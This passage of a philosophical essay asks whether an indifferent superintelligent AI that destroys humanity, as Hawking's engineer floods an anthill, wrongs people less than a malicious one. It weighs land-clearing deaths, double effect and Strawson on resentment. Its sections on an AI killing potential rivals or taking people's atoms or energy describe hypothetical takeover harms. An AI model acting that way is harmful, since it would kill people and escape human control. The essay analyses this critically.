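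Finn and Stephens applied the same densities to more recent clearing, which came to 296,000 hectares a year in Queensland and about 13,000 in New South Wales. They concluded that clearing in the two states kills more than 50 million mammals, birds and reptiles every year. As a rough check, the figures in the older reports work out to about 224 deaths per hectare in Queensland and 163 in New South Wales. At those rates, the more recent clearing would kill about 68 million animals a year, so "more than 50 million" is a cautious estimate. Farmers cleared 91 per cent of the Queensland land for pasture.

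The result depends heavily on the assumption that nearly all the animals die. In some species, few die under the machines. In one Australian study of logging, researchers found 65 possums in the hollows of felled trees, and 17 per cent had died when the tree came down. But a study of gliders, possums that can glide between trees, concluded that clear-felling kills over 90 per cent of those living in the area, most presumably within a week. Few of the survivors had moved into the neighbouring forest, although it had space for them. Tree-kangaroos can last longer. Some lived for months among the felled trees, but more died than before the felling, from disease or attacks by dogs or dingoes.

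These deaths are often slow and painful. Machines crush animals or bury them alive, and others burn when workers set fire to piles of cut timber. Many of those that escape starve, overheat or are eaten by predators. An agent indifferent to its victims has no reason to shorten their pain.

Nobody has counted the ants, and the Australian estimates cover only mammals, birds and reptiles. Even these animals have had little official attention. The Australian government's 2006 report on the state of the environment gave a "very rough" figure of about four billion animals killed by clearing since 1972, and the 2011 and 2016 reports did not update it.

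Crop farming raises the further difficulty of deciding whose deaths to count. In *Field Deaths in Plant Agriculture* (2018), the philosophers Bob Fischer and Andy Lamey collected the available evidence on animals killed in growing crops. The published figures can yield an estimate of about 7.3 billion deaths a year in the United States, but Fischer and Lamey think this is probably much too high because the data are thin and come from a few species and crops.

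They also point out that the total depends on a philosophical question. In a 1993 study, Tom Tew and David Macdonald put radio collars on 33 wood mice in English fields and followed them through the harvest. The combine harvester killed one mouse, and predators such as owls and weasels killed another 17 once the crop no longer hid them. The farmer killed 3 per cent of the mice if he is responsible only for what his machine does, and 55 per cent if he is also responsible for exposing them to predators. The same question applies to an AI that never touches us but takes the energy we live on.

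### Cruelty law and clearing permits

Under Queensland's Criminal Code, someone who unlawfully kills or seriously injures an animal, intending to inflict severe pain or suffering, can go to prison for up to seven years. The offence covers people who inflict pain as a means to something else as well as people who enjoy it, but its obvious target is someone acting from malice. A farmer in the same state with permission to clear a hectare of bush may kill more than 200 mammals, birds and reptiles, many of them painfully, without committing an offence.

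Finn and Stephens examined the clearing rules of the five Australian states with the most deforestation. The rules list many harms, including loss of biodiversity, salty soil, dirty water and greenhouse gas emissions. No state's rules mention the suffering of animals living on the land or require officials to consider it. A threatened species gets some protection, but officials mainly consider the effect on its population. In Lillehammer's terms, the officials are concerned about animals in one respect and indifferent in another, because a possum's death matters to the decision only if it affects how many possums are left.

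Finn and Stephens argue that clearing causes harm of a kind that the law would prohibit if someone inflicted it on a single wild animal in other circumstances. South Australia's animal welfare statute, for example, defines harm as any form of damage, pain, suffering or distress, which includes what happens to a possum under a bulldozer. They do not claim that clearing is a cruelty offence under existing law, although they think a prosecutor might have a case where the clearing was itself illegal.

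This contrast is weak evidence that malice is much worse than indifference, because legislators have other reasons for treating the two differently. Clearing land produces food and income, and farmers are a powerful lobby. Torturing a possum produces nothing that anyone but the torturer wants, and torturers may go on to hurt people.

The law does punish indifference in some cases. In Queensland, an owner who lets his dog starve because he can't be bothered to feed it commits an offence, even if he has nothing against the dog. He took charge of the dog, so the law gives it a claim on his attention. A farmer with a permit may be just as indifferent to the possums living on his land, but he hasn't taken charge of them, and the law gives them no such claim. Legislators could give wild animals a claim by requiring permit applicants to estimate how many will die, which Finn and Stephens mention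 as one possible reform.

### The consistency argument

If we excuse the engineer, it may seem that we have to excuse a machine that treats us as he treats the ants. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The engineer does the ants no wrong by killing them as a side effect of his project, even though he gives their deaths no weight.
2. He does them no wrong because he is so far superior to them.
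3. A superintelligent being could be as far superior to us as he is to the ants.
4. What excuses one agent also excuses any other agent in the same position.
5. So a superintelligent being would do us no wrong by killing us as a side effect of its project, even if it gave our deaths no weight.

Neither Hawking nor Tegmark argues for this conclusion. They were warning people to avoid ending up like the ants, which is good advice whether or not the engineer wrongs the ants. But their comparison relies on readers identifying with the engineer as an ordinary, decent person, so that they see an agent needn't be wicked to destroy us. Once readers accept that he is decent, they may find it hard to say what would be wrong with the machine.

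The third step is a claim about what is possible, and Hawking accepted something close to it. He wrote in another Reddit answer that an intelligence explosion might produce machines whose intelligence exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails. The fourth step is hard to deny, since we can't excuse ourselves on grounds we refuse to apply to others. Anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion therefore has to reject the first or second step.

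### Power and moral status

The second step is plausible only because "superior" can mean more powerful, more intelligent, or higher in moral status. Tegmark explains the ants' fate by the engineer's power in *Scientific American* and by the engineer's intelligence in the Big Think video. Both explain well why the ants lose, but neither explains why the engineer does them no wrong.

Suppose the valley contains a village instead of an anthill, and the villagers are as helpless against the engineer as the ants were. Almost everyone would say he must not flood the valley until the people are safe. But if his power excused him for drowning the ants, it would also excuse him for drowning the villagers, and so would his intelligence if he were clever enough. Our reason for excusing him must therefore have been something about ants.

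This reply needs an account of what people have that ants lack. One common answer is that people can act on reasons, make plans for their lives and hold one another to account. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that such a capacity is a threshold: anyone who has it is a person, and a being with much more of it would reason better but would not be a higher kind of person. If he is right, a superintelligent being would have no more right to kill us than a genius has to kill someone of average intelligence.

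The threshold view has two well-known difficulties. Newborn babies and some people with severe brain damage can't make plans or hold anybody to account, but hardly anyone thinks we may drown them to make room for a reservoir. Defenders of a threshold need a different property that includes these people, or another reason for protecting them. Defenders also need to show that there is no second threshold above ours. If ants could think about it, they might suppose that the highest status belonged to animals that live in colonies. Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that anyone who ranks people above animals has to ask whether some higher being could rank itself above people in the same way. We may be unable to imagine the property such a being would have.

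But even if moral status comes in degrees and has no upper limit, it doesn't follow that a superintelligent being could justifiably kill all of us to finish its work slightly sooner. Suppose a person counts for a million ants, and a superintelligent being counts for a million people. Eight billion people would then count for as much as 8,000 such beings. The being might be justified in killing one of us to save itself, but it could no more kill all of us to save a little time than we could kill 8,000 people for that reason. It would also be wrong to give our deaths no weight at all, since each of us would still count for a millionth as much as the being.

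The same is true of the ants. On these numbers, a nest of 10,000 counts for a hundredth of a person. A dam that supplies a whole region easily justifies destroying the nest, but saving the ants may also justify spending ten minutes moving them with a shovel. The first step therefore combines two claims that should be kept separate, that the engineer may kill the ants and that he may treat their deaths as nothing. The second is true only if ants have no moral status. If they have even a little, he can be justified in flooding the valley and still be wrong to disregard their deaths.

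### Accepting the conclusion

Some people might accept that a superior being would do us no wrong by destroying us. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark lists "Humans deserve to be replaced" among ill-informed opinions about AI. He suggests asking any parent how they would feel if you replaced their child with a machine, and whether they would like a say in the decision.

The appeal to how parents feel is a weak answer. Parents would also hate to lose a child to an avalanche, which wrongs nobody, and the fact that ants defend their young doesn't show that we wrong them. The suggestion about having a say is better. People, unlike ants, can understand a proposal to replace them, object to it and give their reasons, and a being that could hear them would have to explain why none of this counts.

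Someone who accepts the conclusion must also show that the machine's project is worth something. The engineer's dam brings electricity to people, and we weigh their interests against the ants'. A machine might be far better than us at everything it does and have no experiences, as the teacher believed of software. It would then be superior to us only in the way that a crane is superior to a weightlifter. If nothing can go well or badly for it, and its project benefits nobody else, there is nothing to weigh against our deaths. So even people who think higher beings may sacrifice lower ones can't excuse a machine merely because it is intelligent. Its project would have to serve interests, its own or someone else's, that outweigh ours.

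Even if we accepted that a machine was doing us no wrong, we would still be free to switch it off to save our lives, just as an ant does nothing wrong by biting the engineer. We would only have to give up the idea that the machine owed us something.

### Whether our own practice is wrong

The remaining option is to deny the first step and say that the engineer wrongs the ants. On this view, we should condemn the machine for treating us as we treat ants, and we should also change how we treat ants.

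This can be true of ants only if things can go well or badly for them, which most philosophers think requires sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain. Scientists used to doubt that insects were sentient, but the evidence has become harder to dismiss. In *Can insects feel pain?* (2022), Matilda Gibbons and colleagues reviewed the research against eight criteria, such as whether an animal's brain integrates information about injury and whether it tends its wounds. They found strong evidence of pain in adult flies and cockroaches, which met six of the criteria. The evidence for adults of the group that contains ants, bees and wasps was substantial but weaker, partly because researchers had not tested them on every criterion.

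In a separate 2022 experiment, Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between unheated feeders and feeders heated to a harmful 55°C. The bees avoided the hot feeders when both kinds offered equally sweet sugar water, but used the hot ones more as the sugar water in the unheated ones became less sweet. The bees seemed to weigh the heat against the sugar, as we would expect if the heat felt unpleasant and the sugar was sometimes worth it. A simple reflex would make them pull away from heat regardless of the reward.

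This doesn't prove that it felt unpleasant. The biologist Shelley Adamo has argued that engineers could build a robot that makes similar trade-offs without feeling anything, and that evolution may not have favored a capacity for pain in insects' small brains. Some insects also behave in ways that are hard to reconcile with pain, such as putting their full weight on a crushed leg. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which a group of scientists and philosophers launched in 2024, states that there is at least "a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in insects, and that it is irresponsible to ignore this possibility in decisions that affect them.

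If that is right, the engineer can't treat the anthill as he treats the soil. He may be unsure whether the ants feel anything, but someone unsure whether a building is empty doesn't demolish it as though he knew it was. A small chance that thousands of ants will suffer gives him a small reason to spare them. That reason could well be too small to stop the dam, but it may be enough to justify the ten minutes with the shovel.

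The case against our practice does not depend on ants, because people also kill possums and koalas by the million in the same way, and few scientists doubt that they can suffer. For possums and koalas, the critic has to show that we could avoid the killing, or at least do less of it without giving up something more important. Finn and Stephens grant that wild animals suffer a great deal even when people leave them alone, but they argue that the harm from clearing is direct and demonstrable, and that people could avoid or reduce it. They call ignoring this harm "wilful blindness". They ask officials to find out how much harm a proposal will do, how severe it will be, whether to avoid it, and how to minimise it if they go ahead, but they don't ask governments to ban clearing.

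That complaint is more about disregard than killing. An official who followed their advice might still approve many of the same permits, and many of the same animals would die. But she would give those deaths some weight, and if two routes for a road were otherwise equally good, she would choose the one that killed fewer animals.

Even if our practice is wrong, an accusation against a machine that copies it can still be true. A person who has flooded anthills all his life without a thought would certainly sound hypocritical if he accused a machine of ignoring him, but hypocrisy affects only who may make the accusation. A thief whose house is burgled is still the victim of a crime. The machine would also kill young children, who have never cleared any land or decided what to do about the ants.

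## Two bombers: being used, being removed, being in the way

Hawking's engineer drowns the ants, but his dam would work just as well if they all escaped. Many philosophers think such a killing is easier to justify than one the killer needs to achieve a goal, and they usually debate this using the example of two bomber pilots. The terror bomber drops her bombs on civilians so that their government, fearing more slaughter, will surrender. The strategic bomber destroys an arms factory, knowing that the blast will kill people who live nearby. Suppose both pilots are fighting for the same just cause, each raid shortens the war by a month, and each kills a hundred civilians. Most people think only the strategic bomber could be justified.

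Neither pilot needs to hate anyone. The terror bomber wants the civilians dead only as a means, and she would be relieved if the government surrendered before she took off. So the example raises the question of whether some killings without malice are worse than others, rather than comparing malice with indifference. This matters because the machine that would use your atoms and the engineer at his dam may be doing different things.

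### The doctrine of double effect

The usual explanation of the difference between the pilots is the doctrine of double effect. According to this doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Joseph Mangan, writing in 1949, set out four conditions for an act that has both a good and a bad effect:

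- the act itself is good or at least morally neutral;
- the agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one;
- the bad effect is not the means of producing the good one;
- there is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

The terror bomber fails the second and third conditions. The strategic bomber meets them, and whether he meets the fourth depends on how much the factory matters and how many people live beside it. In traditional Catholic teaching, no benefit is large enough to justify killing an innocent person as a means. Secular versions often require only a stronger justification for harm as a means than for the same harm as a side effect.

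In 1977, the just war theorist Michael Walzer argued that the strategic bomber must also try to limit civilian deaths, even if that means taking a greater risk himself or giving up some of the military benefit.

None of these conditions depends on how the pilot feels. *The Doctrine of Double Effect* (Delaney, 2015) describes one pilot who bombs a military target and welcomes the civilian deaths, and another who bombs civilians and regrets it. Delaney thinks the first pilot has the worse character, although the first raid may be permissible and the second is not. Someone who accepts the doctrine can therefore judge a malicious killer's plan morally better than a reluctant killer's.

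This has a limit, because a pilot's pleasure can change his plan. If he sees people running for the shelters and circles back to bomb them, he is aiming at their deaths. His pleasure hasn't changed what he did if he flies home as soon as he has destroyed the factory.

The doctrine barely covers killing from malice. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that almost everyone already thinks it wrong to aim at harm for its own sake, and the doctrine presupposes this. It is meant for people who have a good end and want to know what they may do to achieve it. An agent that destroys us to make paperclips may not have a good end.

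### Quinn's revision

Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber doesn't strictly need anyone to die. Until the war is over, she needs the enemy to believe the civilians are dead. If the civilians all came back to life afterwards, her plan would still have worked. She could therefore claim that she intends only for them to seem dead, and that their actual deaths are a side effect.

Philippa Foot had already described a case that makes such claims look ridiculous. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the water is rising. The potholers trapped behind him blow him up with a stick of dynamite and explain that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse, because his death is too close to what the potholers intended, but she saw that they would struggle to say how close is too close.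 Philosophers call this the closeness problem.

The same excuse could apply to a machine that took your atoms. Its goal is to have the atoms somewhere else, and that goal would be met just as well if you somehow survived their removal.

The philosopher Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to avoid the problem by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because this furthers the agent's purpose, and whether the harm comes from that involvement, rather than whether the agent intends the harm. He calls such cases direct agency and other cases indirect agency. The terror bomber may not strictly intend the civilians to die, but she does intend her bombs to explode on them, and the explosions kill them. The strategic bomber intends nothing for the people near the factory.

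But direct agency is often innocent. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, mention a commander who orders his troops into battle in a justified war. He involves them in his plan and some die, but he presumably does them no wrong. Quinn therefore holds that direct agency makes an act harder to justify only if the act already infringes one of the victim's rights.

Quinn then divides direct agency in two. In opportunistic agency, or harm by use, the agent benefits from the victim's presence. In eliminative agency, or harm by removal, the agent removes an obstacle or difficulty that the victim presents. Jeff McMahan (2018), in *Nonresponsible Killers*, explains that the agent intends both harms as a means, but can use the victim only if she is there, whereas an agent who removes her would rather she weren't. Quinn suggests that we may find fatal use harder to justify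 than fatal removal. He also thinks any direct harm is harder to justify than an indirect one, so he ranks use as the hardest to justify, followed by removal and then side effects.

Quinn's reason is Kantian. If a plan can use people only by sacrificing their lives, bodies or freedom, they should normally take part only if they agree to. An agent who uses them without asking presumes that they are available for its purposes, which Quinn regards as morally offensive. An agent who kills people as a side effect may presume that their deaths matter less than its goal, which he also calls morally questionable, but an agent who uses people makes both presumptions.

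This reason fits being used much better than being removed. Someone who pushes you out of her way wishes you were somewhere else, and doesn't suppose that you are there for her benefit.

### A test for the two images

Two questions sort most cases. The first is whether the agent's plan depends on something happening to the victims. If it doesn't, the harm to them is a side effect. If it does, the second question is whether the agent would be worse off if the victims had never existed. If so, the agent is using them, and if not, the agent is removing them.

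Quinn illustrates the second question with a medical example. Doctors facing a dangerous disease don't have enough resources to treat everyone. In one version, they treat the patients who are easiest to cure and leave the stubborn cases. In the other, they leave the stubborn cases untreated so that they can study how the disease develops. The same patients may die in both versions. But if those patients had never existed, the first doctors would have lost nothing, while the second couldn't have run their experiment.

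The first question separates removal from side effects. In one of McMahan's examples, you are running from a murderer and have to cross a narrow, wobbly bridge with a hiker on it. If you shake the bridge to throw her off, you kill her by removal. If you run across, knowing she will probably fall, you kill her as a side effect. In both cases you would have been better off if she had stayed home.

For an AI, we have to change the second question slightly, because the AI wouldn't exist if people had never existed. We can imagine instead that people died out soon after building it.

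| Case | Does the plan depend on something happening to the victims? | Would the agent be as well off without them? | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terror bomber | Yes | No | Use |
| Strategic bomber | No | Yes | Side effect |
| Engineer floods the valley | No | Yes | Side effect |
| Engineer builds on top of the nest | Yes | Yes | Removal |
| AI takes the energy people live on | No | Yes | Side effect |
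| AI kills people who might build a rival | Yes | Yes | Removal |
| AI takes people's atoms | Yes | Yes | Removal on this test, but arguably use |

The flooded ants' deaths are a side effect, since the engineer wouldn't mind if they escaped to the bank. But in Tegmark's earliest version, the anthill stands where the dam is to go. That engineer has to get rid of the nest before he can pour the concrete, so he kills the ants by removing them. The ants die in both versions, and few readers would notice that the example had changed.

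An AI that takes your atoms is removing you rather than using you, if the test is whether it would be worse off without you. It resembles a surgeon who kills a healthy patient and uses his organs to save five others, since it also makes use of your body. But the surgeon needs a person because he can't get the organs elsewhere, while the AI needs only matter. If people had died out long ago, the atoms now in your body would be in the soil, the sea or the air, and the AI could collect them there. If it just wants mass, a rock would do as well, and human bodies add almost nothing to what the planet already offers. You obstruct only the AI's access to the material you are made of.

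Some people will think the test gives the wrong answer here. Suppose a robber kills a traveller for a gold coin. The coin might have been lying in the road if the traveller had never existed, but that doesn't make the traveller a mere obstacle. We could instead say that an agent uses you whenever its plan uses your body or anything else you have a prior claim to. The AI would then be using you, even if it could have used a rock instead.

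Which definition we choose depends on what we think is wrong with using people. If the wrong is making a person serve a purpose, the AI doesn't commit it, because it has no role for you as a person. If the wrong is taking what belongs to someone else, dismantling a person's body is as clear an example as any. The second definition fits Quinn's reason better, since an AI that takes your body without asking presumes that your body is available.

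The answer also depends on the AI's motive. If it collects so much sunlight that people freeze, they die as a side effect. If it kills them because they might build a rival, as Soares suggested, it kills them to remove a threat. If it then collects their atoms because they are available, it uses only their corpses, and the killing is still a removal. If it keeps some people alive as test subjects, it uses them on either definition.

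On Quinn's ranking, people have a stronger complaint if a machine kills them as possible rivals than if it takes the sunlight and they freeze to death. Many of the victims would find that hard to accept, because the machine had at least noticed the people it killed as rivals.

### Whether the closeness problem comes back

Fischer and colleagues argue that Quinn's account still faces the closeness problem. In their example, Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he persuades Sam to drive to a coffeehouse. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing nearby and will hit and kill Sam, and they do. Jack involved Sam in something to further his own purpose, and Sam died as a result, so this is direct agency on Quinn's definition. But Jack seems more like the strategic bomber, since he needed Sam out of the library and gained nothing from Sam's death.

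Quinn could reply that the harm must come from exactly the thing that serves the agent's purpose. Sam's absence from the library helped Jack, but the drive killed Sam. Fischer and colleagues answer that this reply also excuses the terror bomber, because the civilians' appearing to be dead helped her, but the bombs killed them. To get both cases right, Quinn would have to say how closely the useful thing and the harm must be connected, which he wanted to avoid.

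They also have a simpler objection. A terror bomber aims at a school, misses, and hits a hospital. What she intended for the children never happened, so on Quinn's definition the deaths in the hospital result from indirect agency. But nobody would think her bad aim made the raid easier to justify.

McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, offers a repair that classifies an act by the effects the agent intends it to have on someone. The act is direct if one of those effects is bad for that person, or if the agent believes that the effect is a harm or will be enough to cause a serious one. The pilot who misses the school is then in the same position as the pilot who hits it. The terror bomber can't excuse herself by saying she only needs the civilians to seem dead, because she knows that what she intends for them will kill them. The AI also can't excuse itself by saying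 it only wants people's atoms, if it knows that people don't survive being taken apart.

*The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* replies to the closeness problem differently, by separating harms that the intended act constitutes from harms that it merely causes. Blowing a man to pieces constitutes killing him, while destroying a factory only causes deaths in the houses next door. The potholers and the AI therefore intend a killing, and the strategic bomber doesn't.

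Neither repair deals with every case. Quinn discussed an example he credited to David Lewis, in which a bomber's enemies will surrender when they see the explosion from far away, an instant before it kills anybody. Quinn replied that this bomber still intends his bombs to explode over the civilians. Fischer and colleagues change the example so that the enemy surrenders on seeing an optical illusion, which the plane creates on its final approach, when nobody can stop the bombs from falling. This bomber doesn't need anything to happen to the civilians. Even on McMahan's definition, he seems to be killing them as a side effect, but his raid is surely no better than the original one.

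Delaney thinks that the closeness problem has no technical solution and that people applying the doctrine will sometimes have to rely on judgement. That may be reasonable for a pilot, but critics can point to experiments which found that people are readier to call a harm intended when they already disapprove of it. If our judgement about whether the AI "uses" us depends on how wrong we already think its action is, we can't use that label to explain why the action is wrong.

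### Whether being used is worse

Even if we could sort the cases perfectly, we would still need a reason to think the sorting matters. Fischer and colleagues test whether it does with a bomb that is about to go off in a library, next to extremely valuable books. In one version, we ask Mary, who doesn't know about the bomb, to fetch the box that contains it. She carries it away from the books and it kills her. In another, Mary is working at the far end of the library, and we carry the bomb to her table, put it down and run.

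We use Mary in the first version. In the second, her death is a side effect, because all we needed was somewhere to put the bomb. Fischer and colleagues find the two acts equally hard to justify. They think our treatment of Mary in the second version is so objectionable partly because her death serves no purpose. She didn't agree to the risk in either version, so if the wrong lies in the lack of consent, both versions involve it.

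Quinn can say that we treat Mary's life as less important than some books in both versions, but that the first has a second fault because we also treat her as ours to use. This is a fair reply, but it gives us little reason to think that treating her as ours to use is a large additional fault. Once we know that somebody let Mary die to save books, it hardly seems to matter how she came to be near the bomb.

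The distinction between using and removing someone is also hard to defend. Jonathan Quong argues that we may kill an innocent person who threatens us, but not an innocent bystander, because we only remove the first, while we use the second as a tool for our survival. Ross replies that we have no reason to believe that killing by use is generally worse than killing by removal.

The moral difference between removing someone and killing her as a side effect also looks small. McMahan thinks you may not shake the hiker off the bridge to save your own life, or run across it if doing so will kill her. If five people are fleeing, they may run across, because saving their lives justifies the risk to her.

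McMahan also points out that a person can use people and still care about them. Someone might kill one innocent person to save a very large number, but refuse to do it for a smaller number, and accept a serious loss to make the death painless. The victim's life clearly counts for something with her. Someone who kills people as a side effect may not care about them at all. Whoever caused the flood, for example, may have cared less about an ant killed in it than a reluctant kidnapper cares about a hostage.

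### What a killing means

In *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1998), Sophia Reibetanz argues that Quinn's reason is better suited to judging people than their actions. In her example, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a sixth for his organs. He wouldn't mind doing it, but he refrains because he wants a promotion and a senior colleague would disapprove. It reflects badly on him that he thinks of the sixth patient as available for use, but he is right not to kill him. If acting from that attitude made an act wrong, sparing the patient would be wrong.

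Judith Jarvis Thomson makes a related objection, which Delaney discusses. Two pilots fly identical missions, and each destroys a military target and kills the same civilians. The first pilot aims at the civilians and foresees that the target will also be destroyed, while the second aims at the target and foresees that the civilians will die. Thomson agrees that the first pilot is a worse man, but she sees no moral difference between the missions.

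Scanlon also denies that the bombers' aims settle what they may do, but he explains differently why terror bombing is wrong. Killing is normally forbidden, and war provides an exception for attacks that can be expected to destroy enemy forces or their weapons. Killing some of a population to frighten the rest doesn't fall under this exception. The strategic bomber has a justification because he is bombing a factory, which the terror bomber ordinarily isn't doing. If she knew that there was a factory under her bombs, she would have the same justification, even if she didn't care about the factory.

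Her aim would still affect what her act means, which for Scanlon is its significance for her relations with other people. The families of the dead could then have reason to blame her more than they blame the strategic bomber, even though both missions were permissible.

Delaney replies that an intention is sometimes part of what a person does. Calling a killing a murder, for instance, implies something about the killer's intention, and an attack on civilians to break their morale is a different kind of act from an attack on a factory. He also mentions William Fitzpatrick's suggestion that an act is permissible if somebody could have done the same thing for a good end and caused the harm only as a side effect. This would save the doctrine from Thomson's objection, but permissibility would no longer depend on what this particular pilot intended, which is most of what Scanlon wanted to show.

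One of McMahan's cases is harder for Scanlon. It starts to rain, and you ask your rich uncle to go out and roll up your car windows. There is a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will kill him, and it does. In the innocent version, you ignored the risk because it was so small. In the other, you sent him out because you hoped he would die and leave you his money. McMahan thinks your intention completely changes the morality of what you did, although you didn't violate your uncle's rights by asking in either version.

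Scanlon could answer that anyone may ask a relative to roll up some windows, and that the second version is terrible because of what the request shows about how you regard your uncle. This seems right, at least for such a tiny risk. A stranger who overheard you would have had no reason to stop your uncle from going out, though your uncle would have good reason to change his will afterwards.

If Scanlon is right, whether an AI may kill people depends on whether there is a good enough reason for the killing. Whether it uses them, removes them or kills them as a side effect doesn't by itself make a difference. These distinctions could still affect what the killing means to its victims. A person may resent being raw material more than being an obstacle, or may think it worst of all to have played no part in the plan.

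### Side effects without a good end

Everyone in this debate agrees that a harm is not excusable just because it is a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. He intends only to relieve the pain, but he has no excuse, because relieving that pain does not justify a death. An AI that freezes everyone to make more paperclips has no excuse either, if the paperclips benefit nobody.

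An unconcerned agent also fails Walzer's condition. The strategic bomber has to fly lower, or choose another night, if that will save lives without too great a sacrifice. An agent that gives its victims no weight will never give anything up for them, so if it kills few people, that is luck. It therefore can't claim the strategic bomber's excuse, even when its goal is a good one, unless there was no sacrifice it ought to have made to spare people.

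But killing people as a side effect could still be less wrong than using them, even when neither is justified. Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot who kills 100 people as a side effect must save at least 100 others to be justified, while one who kills 100 people by using them must save at least 1,000. A pilot who saves nobody falls short by 100 in the first case and by 1,000 in the second. If how wrong an act is depends on how far the agent falls short, using people is still much worse.

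Alternatively, the distinction may be a concession to people who are pursuing something important and can't avoid doing harm, in which case it doesn't apply to an agent with no such purpose. The bomb in the library supports this view, since books are not worth a life and the difference between Mary's two deaths seems to disappear. So does the bridge, where one life isn't enough to justify killing the hiker in either way. This evidence is not conclusive, because both acts in each case are so clearly wrong that we may fail to notice that one is somewhat worse.

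It is therefore reasonable to allow that an agent that uses people for a worthless end may wrong them a little more than one that kills them as a side effect of pursuing it. There is much less reason to think that killing people to remove them is worse than killing them as a side effect. Nothing in the doctrine makes an indifferent killing a minor wrong. If a pilot destroyed the arms factory in peacetime because it spoiled the view from his house, and the bombing killed a hundred people next door, he could truthfully say that he never meant to hurt them, but he would still have wronged them gravely.

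## The trodden hand: disregard as a wrong of its own

When a pilot kills a hundred people for the sake of a view, their families may feel that he not only caused those deaths but also treated a hundred lives as if they were nothing. The best-known illustration of this feeling is in P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), where he imagines someone treading on his hand. If the person does it by accident while trying to help him, the pain may be just as sharp as if they do it "in contemptuous disregard of my existence" or from a wish to injure him. But Strawson says he will generally feel a kind and degree of resentment in "the second case" that he won't feel in the first.

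Strawson contrasts a person who treads on his hand while trying to help him with one who does it out of disregard for him or a wish to hurt him. He also groups disregard with malice elsewhere in the lecture, where he calls resentment a reaction to "injury or indifference" and says we expect other people to show us neither active ill will nor "indifferent disregard". He never says which of these is worse, and didn't need to, because his subject was free will. He wanted to show that holding people responsible rests on feelings such as resentment and gratitude, and that we wouldn't give these up if we learned that every action has a prior cause.

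The helper differs from the other two in quality of will, an idea that later philosophers took from this lecture. Strawson supports it with a parallel case about gratitude. If someone's actions help you get what you want, you benefit whatever he intended. But you will be grateful only if he meant to help you, and not if he had some other aim and your benefit was a by-product that he may even have regretted.

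The example shows that we resent something besides the pain, but not that disregard is a separate wrong. Resentment is a kind of blame, and a person can deserve more blame without having wronged anybody more. Strawson gets closer to establishing a separate wrong when he observes that the injury sometimes lies mainly or entirely in the attitude, as with deliberate rudeness, insults and "studied indifference".

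Studied indifference is a poor guide to real indifference, though. A man who deliberately ignores you at a party cares very much that you notice. Lillehammer calls something similar "exclusionary indifference", such as ignoring one colleague's disappointment to show everybody who your real friends are. The plan depends on the person being ignored, so an agent that has never thought about you isn't doing this to you.

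A near miss is better evidence that disregard is a wrong of its own. Suppose a man brings his boot down without caring whether your hand is there, and misses it by an inch. He hasn't hurt you, but he seems to owe you an apology. Strawson's account of forgiveness explains why. Asking for forgiveness is partly admitting that you showed an attitude the other person might properly resent, and renouncing it. The man can do both even though he caused no injury.

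### Being slighted

The idea that people mind the attitude more than the injury is much older than Strawson. Aristotle, in the *Rhetoric*, defines anger as a painful impulse to take revenge for an unjustified slight against oneself or one's friends. To slight something is to hold an active opinion that it is obviously of no importance. He names three kinds of slight:

- contempt, which we feel for whatever we think unimportant;
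- spite, which is thwarting someone's wishes so that he won't get what he wants, rather than to get it ourselves;
- insolence, which is shaming someone for the pleasure of it.

He then adds cases in which the offender seems to hold no active opinion. We get angry with people who are indifferent to the pain they cause us, who forget our names, or who fail to notice what we need. He explains that people notice the needs of those they care about, so failing to notice ours is a sign that they think little of us.

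Aristotle was teaching public speakers how to make an audience angry, so he describes what angers people without claiming that their anger is always justified. For example, he says we get angry with people who bring bad news, as if they didn't care how much it hurt us, but a messenger has usually done nothing wrong.

Aristotle's spiteful man wants to frustrate someone and gains nothing else by it, which is close to wanting harm for its own sake. Aristotle still classes spite as a slight, because the spiteful man must think his victim can neither hurt him nor do him any good worth mentioning. Otherwise he would be afraid of the victim or try to make friends with him. On this view, some malice already contains the low opinion of the victim that makes contempt offensive.

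It also follows that you don't slight a person you fear. An AI doesn't slight people if it kills them because they might build a rival, but it does if it takes their atoms just because the atoms are available. This may be why being killed as a threat can seem less insulting than freezing to death because a machine took the sunlight.

Aristotle's account depends on rank, however. He says that a man expects special respect from those beneath him in birth, ability or goodness, and that slights from inferiors are especially infuriating because they have no right to slight us. Someone who accepted this might conclude that a superior being could justifiably slight us, as the engineer ignores the ants.

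Adam Smith describes a complaint that people of any rank can have in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He writes that when someone injures us, we are chiefly enraged by "the little account which he seems to make of us". The offender unreasonably prefers himself to us, and seems to imagine that he may sacrifice other people whenever it suits his convenience or mood. Smith thinks this attitude often shocks us more than all the harm we have suffered.

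Smith supports the point by asking what would satisfy us. We want our enemy to suffer in return, but also to know why he is suffering, to repent, and to realise that we didn't deserve such treatment. Revenge that can't achieve this is always imperfect. If we minded only the harm, we would have no reason to care what he thought of us.

The man who enrages Smith is more like an unconcerned killer than a malicious one. He sacrifices others for his convenience and would presumably leave them alone if they weren't in his way. Someone who hates you may ruin himself to ruin you, so he isn't really putting himself first.

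But self-preference can't be essential to disregard. A machine that valued only paperclips would make them out of its own parts as readily as out of us, if that produced more. A fanatic who burns down a village for his cause, and would gladly burn with it, hasn't put himself above the villagers, but their families have no less reason to be angry. Aristotle says that we feel calm towards people who treat themselves as they have treated us, since nobody can slight himself, but that seems wrong when the stakes are high.

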